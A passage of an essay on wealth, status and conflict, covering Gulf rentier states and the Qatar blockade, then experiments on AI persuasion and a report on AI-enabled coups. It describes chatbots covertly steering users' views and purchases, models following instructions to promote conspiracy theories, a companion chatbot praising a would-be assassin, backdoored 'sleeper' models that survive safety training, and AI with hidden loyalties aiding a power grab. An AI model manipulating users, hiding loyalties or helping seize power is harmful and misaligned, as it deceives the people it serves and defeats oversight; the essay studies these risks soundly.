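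Qatar is the extreme case. By the figures in the International Monetary Fund's review *Qatar* (2018), the country's oil and gas output in 2017 was worth about $55 billion, or roughly $180,000 for each of its about 300,000 citizens. Saudi Arabia is a weaker example because it has much less oil per head and many Saudis work in ordinary private jobs.

### Who does the work

Most people in Qatar, the UAE and Kuwait are migrant workers and their families, largely from South Asia and poorer Arab countries. Migrants do most of the building, driving, cleaning and nursing. Citizens make up about one in eight residents of Qatar and the UAE, and about a third in Kuwait. A migrant's right to stay has traditionally depended on an employer, and very few migrants can become citizens however long they stay.

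These states therefore need a lot of labour, but little of it has to come from their own citizens. In a comparison with an AI economy, the migrants correspond to the machines, because they do the work and have no say in how the government spends the proceeds. But unlike machines, the migrants have needs, and they have little share in the abundance around them.

### What rulers need from their people

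A rentier state funds itself from resource income and depends little on its citizens' taxes or labour. The economist Hossein Mahdavy described such states in a 1970 study of Iran, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in the 1980s.

A ruler who lives on taxes has to bargain with his citizens, because they can hide their income, stop work or demand a say in return. Oil revenue comes from foreigners, so a ruler who lives on it can leave his citizens untaxed, give them jobs and benefits, and pay for a large police force with what is left. Citizens who want a parliament then can't pressure him by withholding taxes or work.

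In 2011, as uprisings spread across the Arab world, Kuwait's ruler gave every citizen about $3,500 and more than a year of free basic food. Saudi Arabia announced around $130 billion of extra spending. Bahrain had less oil, and its Sunni monarchy had long kept the Shia majority from power. It was the only Gulf Arab state to face a large, organised protest movement. The monarchy crushed the protests with Saudi help (Crisis Group, *Gulf Arab Reconciliation Hides Simmering Tensions*, 2023).

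Kuwait fits the theory less well. For most of the time since 1963 it had an elected parliament that could question ministers and block laws, although the government hardly needed its voters' money. The emir suspended the parliament in 2024.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

The political scientist Michael Ross has tested the theory across countries. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), he reported robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

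Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had challenged such findings in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states differ from others in many ways that researchers can't measure, and any of these might explain why they are autocratic. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, using records going back as far as 1800. They found no sign that growing resource wealth held democracy back.

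In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and argued that most of those years can't be used to test the theory. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and the money began to reach the rulers.

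From 1940 to 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. With the threshold at $500 per person, they did so at five times the rate.

Haber and Menaldo also pointed out that most of 53 resource-reliant countries grew more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross replied that countries without oil had progressed much further. The gains in resource-reliant countries are therefore no evidence that oil is harmless to democracy, since those countries might have gained more without it.

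This is a good answer, but another explanation is possible. Many of the new democracies after 1980 were in Latin America and Eastern Europe, where military governments and then Soviet power collapsed, while many of the oil states were Gulf monarchies under American protection. Comparing a country with its own past can't rule out the effect of a change that affected only some regions. Oil probably does help autocrats stay in power, but it is hard to say how much.

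An autocrat who is secure at home can still quarrel with his neighbours, and his citizens have little chance to stop him. When the UAE cut ties with Qatar in 2017, its attorney general warned that anyone who expressed sympathy for Qatar could face up to 15 years in prison.

### The blockade of Qatar

On 5 June 2017, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar without warning. They closed their airspace and ports to Qatari traffic, and Saudi Arabia shut Qatar's only land border, the route for much of its food. The three Gulf states also gave their citizens in Qatar two weeks to come home, which split up families.

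Later that month the four governments gave Qatar ten days to accept 13 demands. The Los Angeles Times printed them in full in *Will Qatar agree to Arab countries' new list of demands?* (2017), and the table groups them by what was at stake.

| What was at stake | Number of demands | What Qatar would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist groups and political opponents | 5 | Cut ties with the Muslim Brotherhood and others, stop funding people its neighbours called terrorists, hand over wanted men and files on opposition groups |
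| Foreign alignment | 3 | Scale back relations with Iran, close a Turkish military base, fall in line with the other Gulf states |
| News media | 2 | Shut down Al Jazeera, its international television network, and other outlets it paid for |
| Money | 1 | Pay compensation, with the sum left open |
| Enforcement | 2 | Accept the deadline, and then audits for more than a decade |

The four countries' aims differed. Crisis Group reports that the UAE cared most about Qatar's relationship with the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement with branches in many Arab countries. Saudi Arabia worried more about Qatar's independent foreign policy, including its dealings with Iran. Qatar had also competed with both of them for influence in Egypt, Libya and Tunisia since the uprisings of 2011 (Good Authority, *Saudi Arabia just lifted Qatar’s 43-month blockade. How did this rift end?*).

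The blockade of Qatar was mainly a dispute over power and had almost nothing to do with material need. Qatar's neighbours saw political Islam as a threat to rule by royal families, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Arab states hand Qatar 13 demands to lift blockade*. A movement that claims religious authority and wins elections can threaten a king however rich he is. Status also mattered a good deal, since Saudi Arabia expected a small neighbour to follow its lead.

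Qatar refused, and a government spokesman said the real aim was to limit its sovereignty and outsource its foreign policy. About $40 billion, roughly a quarter of a year's output, left its banks, and property prices fell 11% in 2017. But the central bank and the state's investment fund replaced the lost deposits, and the IMF still estimated growth of 2.1% that year. Imports recovered in less than four months, according to Moody's figures in MEED's *Moody’s changes Gulf nation outlook from negative to stable*. These figures don't show how fast Qatar would have grown without the blockade, but its citizens never came close to real hardship.

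The blockading states accepted losing trade and Qatari customers, but they were less willing to damage their own power supply. The UAE kept importing about 2 billion cubic feet of Qatari gas a day through an undersea pipeline, according to the research firm Marmore MENA.

### Why nobody invaded

The crisis may have come close to war. In September 2017 Kuwait's emir, who was mediating, said in Washington that "we have stopped any military action" (Al Arabiya, *Trump offers to mediate talks on Qatar crisis*, 2017). The four governments quickly dismissed some of his comments in a statement and said they had never considered force (Dawn, *Trump hails Kuwait mediation on Qatar; Arab states react*, 2017).

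Wealth was not the only reason for the restraint. Qatar hosted about 10,000 American troops, and Turkey sent more soldiers to its base there after the blockade began. An invader would have risked fighting American forces, Turkish forces or both.

The blockade ended in January 2021 at a summit in Al-Ula, Saudi Arabia. Qatar had not met any of the 13 demands, and Sudetic and Cafiero (2021) called the outcome a victory for the Qatari government. By then Islamist parties had lost ground across the region, and Donald Trump, who had at first praised the blockade, had lost the 2020 election. Saudi Arabia had also learned that it might face Iran without American help, because the United States did not retaliate when missiles and drones struck Saudi oil facilities in 2019. Crisis Group adds that Saudi leaders feared instability would scare off the investors they needed for Vision 2030, their plan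 to make the economy less dependent on oil.

So wealth helped both to prolong the dispute and to end it. Saudi Arabia's economic ambitions gave it a reason to settle, but Qatar's savings had let it hold out for three and a half years. A poor country that lost its main food route might have given in within weeks.

### Wars in other people's countries

The Gulf monarchies have been less restrained abroad. Saudi Arabia and the UAE intervened in Yemen's civil war in 2015 to fight the Houthis, an armed movement supported by Iran. A United Nations report estimated that the war had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, most of them from hunger, disease and other indirect causes. Yemen is one of the world's poorest countries, and nearly all of the dead were Yemenis.

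The two allies also backed rival Yemeni forces. AGSI's *A Saudi-UAE Thaw?* (2026), by the Gulf scholar Kristian Coates Ulrichsen, describes how an Emirati-backed group seized much of southern Yemen in December 2025. Saudi air strikes helped drive it back. The following April, the UAE gave two days' notice and left OPEC, the oil exporters' group that Saudi Arabia dominates. Relations improved only in September 2026, when a senior Emirati visited Riyadh for the first time since the rift. Al-Monitor's *UAE vice president visits Saudi Arabia in first visit since rift* (2026) reported that the Houthis had by then been firing missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia for weeks.

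A rich state's security also depends on its neighbours, some of which may be poorer and want its wealth. Iraq, deep in debt after eight years of war with Iran, had a large material motive when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. It held Kuwait's oil fields until an American-led coalition drove it out. Hellyer (2026), in *How the Iran War Forced the Gulf to Rethink Its Security*, argues that after this year's war with Iran the Gulf monarchies have little choice but to build a credible system of collective defence.

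### Do states fight for standing?

Several scholars think this kind of rivalry is the usual cause of war. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow examined 94 wars since 1648 that involved a great power or a rising one, and judged what motivated the side that started each war. He counted 107 motives, because some wars had more than one.

| Motive | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
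| Standing, meaning rank among states | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

If these figures are right, abundance would have removed the motive for very few of the wars. But the figures depend on Lebow's reading of what past rulers wanted. A king who seized a province gained rank, taxes and a safer border at once, so another historian might classify many of the cases differently. A list of wars also leaves out the times when a state wanted more standing but didn't fight for it.

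Jonathan Renshon tried to avoid having to guess what leaders were thinking. For *Fighting for Status* (2017), he estimated each state's standing from the embassies other states sent it, then compared that rank with its military and economic strength. States that ranked lower than their strength suggested were more likely to start conflicts, and states that won tended to rise in standing. He also ran an experiment with senior officials studying at Harvard. Those he had prompted to worry about losing status put more money into a failing investment, although feeling powerful partly offset this effect.

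Embassies are an imperfect measure, because governments also send diplomats where they have trade to protect. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent argued in a 2021 review that much research of this kind confuses status with honour and authority, which may have different effects. Qatar doesn't fit Renshon's pattern neatly, because its influence was far greater than its size would suggest and the objections came from its larger neighbours.

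Status is therefore a plausible cause of many wars, but Lebow's 58% is a rough judgement. He also expects fewer wars for standing in future, because countries that start wars now tend to lose respect. States can compete in other ways. When the blockade began, Qatar was midway through a $200 billion building programme, partly to prepare for the 2022 football World Cup. The tournament improved Qatar's relations with the UAE, whose president visited to congratulate the emir. This gives some support to Hassabis's hope that football can make rivalry harmless, although Saudi Arabia and the UAE clashed in Yemen three years later.

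### Could AI income work like oil income?

The Gulf also bears on how governments might treat their own people. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that advanced AI would do to most countries what oil did to rentier states. In their account, powerful institutions look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten a leader's hold on power. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears. Spending on schools, for example, would no longer pay for itself by producing better workers.

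The Intelligence Curse predicts a stronger effect from AI than from oil. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to educate its people for other industries, whereas AI would keep improving. Oil states also still need people to staff their armies and ministries. The paper draws a parallel with ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite had bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread more widely. An army of autonomous drones would reverse that change. Ordinary budget decisions would be enough to bring all this about, without anyone plotting a takeover with AI.

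Drago and Laine suggest tracking how much government revenue comes from taxes on AI companies. Corporate taxes of all kinds supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies approach those oil shares, governments will depend much less on their people's earnings.

The analogy with oil is weaker if control of AI spreads beyond a few companies. Oil brings in so much money because few countries have it and producers can limit supply. If many companies sell equally good AI, competition could drive down their profits and leave governments with less AI income to live on. The gains would then go to AI users through low prices.

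### Norway, and the cost of being generous

Norway is the usual counterexample. It discovered oil in 1969 and saved much of the revenue in a public fund, now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, so voters already controlled the government when the oil revenue began. The Intelligence Curse cites a study in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

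This is encouraging for countries that are democracies when AI wealth arrives. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong reasonably objected that Norway differs in too many ways from the Democratic Republic of Congo, the essays' example of failure, for the comparison to show that institutions explain the different outcomes. Norway has also always depended on its people's work. About 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults work. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a great deal of oil money, but no country has tested whether they survive when citizens have also lost their economic value.

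Another reply is that supporting everyone takes a smaller share of income as wealth grows. Suppose a comfortable life costs $30,000 a year. If AI brings in $60,000 per person, a ruler who provides that life for everyone gives up half the income. If AI brings in $3 million per person, he gives up 1%, and even a fairly selfish ruler might pay that to be popular. Drago and Laine worry that a country that taxed AI to support its people would fall behind its rivals. At 1% the handicap would be small, though a ruler in a close enough race might still refuse to pay.

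Oil states show that rulers who can afford to provide for their people don't always do so. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, think rulers share oil wealth mainly when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people under AI, because a government with good surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear. They also point out that a ruler who gives in can later change his mind.

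Even so, $8,000 per person is not vast wealth, and Equatorial Guinea's ruler would have had to give up a large part of it. Qatar is closer to the case optimists have in mind. Its citizens live well, but its generosity is mostly limited to them. The minimum wage it introduced in 2021 was about $275 a month, plus food and lodging. Doubling that for two million workers would cost around $6.6 billion a year, about an eighth of what Qatar's oil and gas were worth in 2017.

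Citizenship is not always secure either. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had given up another nationality when they married Kuwaiti men. Some also lost state jobs and benefits. Oil wealth had given them material security, but the government could change the terms by decree.

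## What experiments show about persuasion and manipulation by AI

A ruler with oil money can do without his citizens' taxes, but he still gains if they believe him. Asahara depended on belief even more, because his followers gave him their savings and labour in the hope of salvation. AI makes it much cheaper to try to change someone's mind, which people want to do for many reasons besides need.

A swindler or an advertiser wants money, a political party wants votes, a sect wants converts, and a controlling husband may want his wife to doubt her friends. Each can persuade openly or manipulate. A fundraiser who gives accurate figures about a charity is persuading, but a shopping assistant that poses as neutral while promoting sponsored products is manipulating, even if everything it writes about them is true. The best experiments so far cover politics, charity and shopping, so they are only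 indirect evidence about sects and abusive partners.

### Debate champions against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how much further AI moved it.

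| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

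The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per chat instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Its lead might therefore be smaller in face-to-face conversation, which the experiments did not test.

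In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, an effect of similar size. But AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour, so a large change of opinion in a survey may not lead to action.

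### Facts, true and false

A larger set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes a chatbot persuasive, with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Other techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

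Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than one point, although many people fear that AI will manipulate them by learning about them. Argyle et al. (2025) also found little benefit from tailoring, and they found little from conversation. Hackenburg and Tappin's team, however, found that a chat was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and its result on conversation is more convincing because its sample was much larger.

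How a model was trained after the initial stage mattered more than its size. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it only about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because of their later training. Even a sect or a minor party could afford one method the researchers tested. They took a small open model, which anyone can download, and added a system that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

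The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling another model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation runs out of good ones.

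Opinions about politicians seem harder to move than opinions about policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials in which a six-minute chat shifted support for presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100, still more than campaigns usually achieve. In surveys of 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

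### How long one conversation lasts

Most of the effect of a single chat wears off. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of it remained after a month. When researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the contest with the debaters and canvassers, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after four and a half months, the earlier chat no longer made a detectable difference to what they gave.

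A campaign that only needs votes on one day could work around this by talking to people the week before, but a sect that wants lifelong members would have to keep talking to them. None of these experiments shows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or whether people would tire of them.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Volunteers in a survey experiment have agreed to talk about politics, which most people rarely do with a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments guarantee that participants receive the message and measure only whether they accept it.

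Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both steps in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks such as planning trips and checking facts. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other users kept the ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

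| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Plausible range for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more opportunities. The rarity of these mentions explains only part of the weak result. After adjusting for which users received the argument, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument.

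Some users also sensed what was happening. People who used the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried harder to change its users' minds would risk losing more of them.

The experiment doesn't rule out a serious danger, though. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could train a model to be subtler. One percentage point could also decide a close election if a popular chatbot reached most voters. But people's views on basic income are probably easier to change than their views on abortion, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

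### When people ask for advice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an electronic book and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about the share expected by chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade them to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did.

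Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced this figure to 40.7% but made the steering very hard to spot, with only about 15% of those shoppers reporting any bias. Most people who had chosen to keep their book rather than take a dollar still kept it after the researchers explained the trick, so the chatbot hadn't talked them into books they disliked.

The results probably differ from those of the basic-income experiment because shoppers had asked for a recommendation, so the chatbot didn't have to wait for a chance to make one. Most people also care less about which novel they read than about government policy. If asking matters, a biased chatbot would have the most political influence over people who ask it how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that such requests made up about 0.01% of American conversations with its model Claude in late September 2026. That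 share could grow as people rely on AI for more decisions.

### Conspiracy theories in both directions

Persuasive AI can spread false beliefs or correct them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions.

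Participants also thought the AI that promoted conspiracies made stronger arguments and taught them more than the one that told the truth. Their trust in AI rose more after talking to the AI that promoted conspiracies.

When another AI conversation corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, belief in the conspiracy theories fell to about 6 points below its starting level. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but no less effective at arguing against them. It could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts.

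Newer models differed widely in how they responded when researchers told them to promote the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro usually followed the instruction and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

These averages can mislead someone worried about fanaticism, because a violent sect, unlike an election campaign, needs only a few converts. In the first experiment, 7% of people who heard the case for a conspiracy moved at least 40 points towards it. They had started out unsure and changed their answer after one chat, which is far from joining a sect, but the result shows that a modest average can include some very large changes.

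AI may be better at weakening people's existing beliefs than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI about housing, immigration and economic policy could make people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but could not make them more confident. If the same is true of extreme beliefs, a recruiter could use AI to weaken someone's existing loyalties but might need a human group, such as Asahara's communes, to turn that person into a fanatic.

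### Fake journalists and a fake research centre

Governments already use AI in secret campaigns. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two of them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how Russian operatives set up the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America but mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in that region. Local researchers, who apparently did not know who they were working for, wrote much of what the center published. The operatives used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents, among other tasks.

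The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and used nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Its activity increased after the war between the United States and Iran began.

Neither operation depended on AI winning arguments. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than posts from fake social media accounts. AI can write large numbers of posts, but it can't easily supply an audience that trusts them. The operatives also used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. One report credited the campaign with drawing a response from a member of the European Parliament, but the operatives had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and nobody has measured how many people they persuaded.

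These are also only the campaigns OpenAI caught. Two months earlier, it had banned accounts promoting another Russian front, a supposed expert group based in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). A state that runs its own model would not appear in such reports.

### Chatbots as friends and partners

Some people talk to a chatbot every day as a friend or romantic partner, which gives it far more chances to influence them than an office assistant has. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that he considered his girlfriend. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

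The chatbot agreed with a lonely man who was losing touch with reality, as a product built to please its users might. Nobody seems to have programmed it to encourage an attack. We can't know whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot, and one case can't show how often this happens.

In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported on a four-week study of 981 ChatGPT users that looked at loneliness and dependence rather than beliefs. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on ChatGPT at the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may not have been the cause.

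The evidence partly supports the idea that people are easier to persuade when they trust the chatbot. Costello and colleagues found that people with more trust in AI changed their beliefs more readily, in either direction, but that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. In the basic-income experiment, the covert chatbot had a larger effect on people who trusted it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither experiment involved the kind of attachment Chail had to his chatbot, so the effect of companion chatbots on beliefs is still largely unknown.

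### What abundance would do to the mix

Material abundance should reduce fraud that people commit because they need money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that used both human operators and a chatbot to target young men in Indonesia. Fewer people would take a job sending romantic messages to strangers if they had a secure home and income. But the person running the scam may want a mansion or a rank that abundance can't provide, and the chatbot reduces the number of employees he needs, just as drones reduce the number of recruits a commander needs.

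Advertising for ordinary goods might shrink too, since companies would earn little by steering people towards something nearly free. They could still profit from advertising positional goods, such as membership in an exclusive club.

Other motives for persuasion would remain under material abundance. Food shortages do not drive the Russian government's campaign against Ukraine, and a preacher who thinks unbelievers are damned would keep trying to convert them even if everyone were well fed. Each attempt at persuasion would also cost less, because campaigns pay canvassers by the hour, whereas one AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once.

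The total number of attempts could therefore rise or fall, depending on how many are financially motivated to begin with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that abundance cuts financially motivated attempts by 80%, while cheap AI multiplies all other attempts by ten. The table starts with 1,000 attempts in each case.

| Financial share at the start | Financial attempts | Other attempts | Total afterwards |
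|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990 → 198 | 10 → 100 | 298 |
| 95% | 950 → 190 | 50 → 500 | 690 |
| 90% | 900 → 180 | 100 → 1,000 | 1,180 |
| 50% | 500 → 100 | 500 → 5,000 | 5,100 |

The total falls only if more than about 92% of attempts were financial at the start. Even in the second row, where it falls by almost a third, 72% of the remaining attempts are non-financial. This matters for defence because a fraudster has to collect money, which gives banks a chance to stop the payment, while someone who only wants to change a vote or win a convert doesn't need a payment.

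More attempts at persuasion don't necessarily mean more influence. If ten times as many messages compete for the same hours of attention, the average message may get a tenth as much. Abundance could add to those hours, though, by giving people more free time. Those who lost the company and purpose they found at work might spend some of that time with chatbots, or with groups that offer belonging, as Aum did. Others would see more of their friends and family, which would make them harder to manipulate. None of the experiments shows which response would be more common.

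### Rival persuaders, wary listeners and corrections

Competing persuaders might cancel each other out, as opposing lawyers are supposed to, but this is largely untested because none of the experiments let two equally capable AIs argue with the same person. Both sides would also have to reach the same people, and someone who confides in a single chatbot hears only one side. Whoever controls the most widely used models could bias every argument, perhaps as part of an attempt to take control of a state.

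People may also learn to be wary of AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 participants a short warning that AI models can try to persuade people and may present information selectively. The warning cut the persuasive effect of a subsequent conversation with an AI by about half, without significantly reducing trust in AI in general.

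Knowing that a message comes from AI doesn't seem to help people resist it. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, described in Hedrih (2026), *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, such labels made no difference to how persuasive the messages were. People may even listen more openly to an opposing view if they think it comes from AI, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*. A warning about the AI's motives probably works better because it gives people a reason to doubt the argument, but it isn't reliable. Among the book buyers, a notice that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each of them reduced the share who chose a promoted product only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

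The evidence is strongest for the third reply, that AI can correct false beliefs. Corrections more than reversed the effect of the conspiracy arguments. Arguing against a theory also changed what people said they would post online much more than arguing for it did, perhaps because they worried about their reputations. The share willing to post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after AI argued against it, but rose by less than 9 points after AI argued for it, whichever model was used.

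In the experiment, however, the correction came immediately after the false claims, and participants had already agreed to take part. In ordinary life, the people who most need correcting may never ask for it, and they may also be the hardest to persuade. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) suggests, from conversations with 336 people, that those with more extreme views may hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees, much as people did when offered money to compromise a sacred value.

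Corrections also depend on developers building models that favour the truth. GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible, but a group that trains its own small model for persuasion can leave out that safeguard.

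## Seizing power with AI, and AI systems that seek power

In March 1920, mutinous troops marched into Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, head of the German government. The army would not fight them, so the elected ministers fled. But senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off the city's trains, water and electricity. He gave up after four days.

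South Korea was a far richer country in December 2024, when its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back from using force. Enough lawmakers got past them to vote the decree down within three hours, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

Taking power by force has always required a good deal of cooperation. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that plotters win mainly by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won, because few soldiers want to die for the losing side. A successful plotter then needs clerks and police who will work for him, even if oil money lets him ignore taxpayers.

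Industrial countries also needed educated citizens to run their new technology, which helped democracy spread. In an 80,000 Hours interview about AI-enabled coups, the researcher Tom Davidson warns that AI could reverse that trend.

### Machines in place of accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy once AI can do the work of its soldiers and officials. It describes three dangers.

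The simplest case is AI loyal to one leader. A president or general could replace staff with systems that follow his instructions, then give an order that human staff would have refused. Suppose a plotter needs 20 people, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting him. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is only 12%. If copies of a single AI model hold those 20 posts, they will probably all behave alike, so a 10% chance of refusal means a 90% chance that they all go along. Real plotters choose their recruits carefully and do better than 12%, but any recruit could still refuse or report them.

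An AI system could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while secretly serving the head of the company that built it, or a foreign government. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave well until a particular signal appeared, and standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. This hidden behaviour was far from a plan to take over a state, but the result means that good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that a model has no other loyalty.

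Finally, a few people with exclusive access to the strongest systems could use them to design weapons, plan strategy or persuade voters, and steadily gain power without doing anything as open as sending troops to parliament. This danger depends heavily on how fast AI improves, because a six-month lead matters little if progress is slow. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) notes that the speed of progress has been Davidson's main subject.

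Much of this assumes AI well beyond today's. Drones have to be built, fueled and repaired, and for now people do most of that work. Rival companies and foreign governments would also have capable AI, and some would side with the people resisting the coup.

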